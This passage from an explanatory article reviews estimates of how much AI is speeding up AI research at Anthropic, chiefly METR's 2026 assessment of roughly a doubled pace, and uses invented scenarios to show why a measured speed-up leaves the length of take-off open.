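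METR's investigation provided an outside check. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR reported a doubled pace for well-defined tasks, relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the reason. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that share very uncertain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people still controlled the research and mostly used AI as an assistant.

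The available figures vary widely, partly because they measure different things:

| Figure | Who estimated it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | Anthropic employees, in informal polls | Their own productivity with the best internal model |
| 8 times | Anthropic | The amount of code contributors merge |
| 1.7 times | Anthropic, in the Haiku 5.5 report | How fast its models' benchmark scores improve |
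| 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | METR | The same, including newer unreleased models |
| 1.4 times | METR | The same kind of estimate, including other companies' models |
| About 2 times (1.3 to 3) | METR | Its overall judgement for well-defined tasks |

METR considered the employees' answers very weak evidence, because the employees had put little effort into them and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate from benchmark scores ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses them.

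These results also give some indication of how well experts predict such things. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, and thinks people who were should ask what they got wrong. Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in a report six weeks earlier.

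Experts therefore expected too much of AI in the 2025 programming trial and, in at least some cases, too little a year later. The two forecasts were about different quantities, but because the errors ran in opposite directions, expert opinion is hard to correct by always adjusting it the same way.

### Why a measured speed-up doesn't settle take-off speed

METR's estimate has weaknesses besides Anthropic's redactions. The benchmark tasks have answers that are easy to check, so scores on them may exaggerate how much AI has improved at messier work. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

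Even a perfect measurement of today's speed-up would leave the length of take-off open, because that depends on how the speed-up changes as AI improves. Suppose take-off requires as much further progress as developers would have made in ten years at the old pace, and research is now going exactly twice as fast. Here are three invented possibilities:

| What happens to the speed-up | Length of take-off | Speed-up after one year |
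|---|---|---|
| It stays at 2 | 5 years | 2 |
| It doubles with every ten old-pace years of progress | 3.6 years | 2.3 |
| It doubles with every two old-pace years of progress | 1.4 years | 6.5 |

METR saw no sign of a serious obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months. But Infobae reports that METR isn't confident in this conclusion, and that its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

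A second measurement a year from now, if it were about as precise as the first, could distinguish a speed-up of 6.5 from one of 2.3, though probably not 2.3 from 2. In the fastest case, take-off would end about five months after forecasters learned that it was fast.
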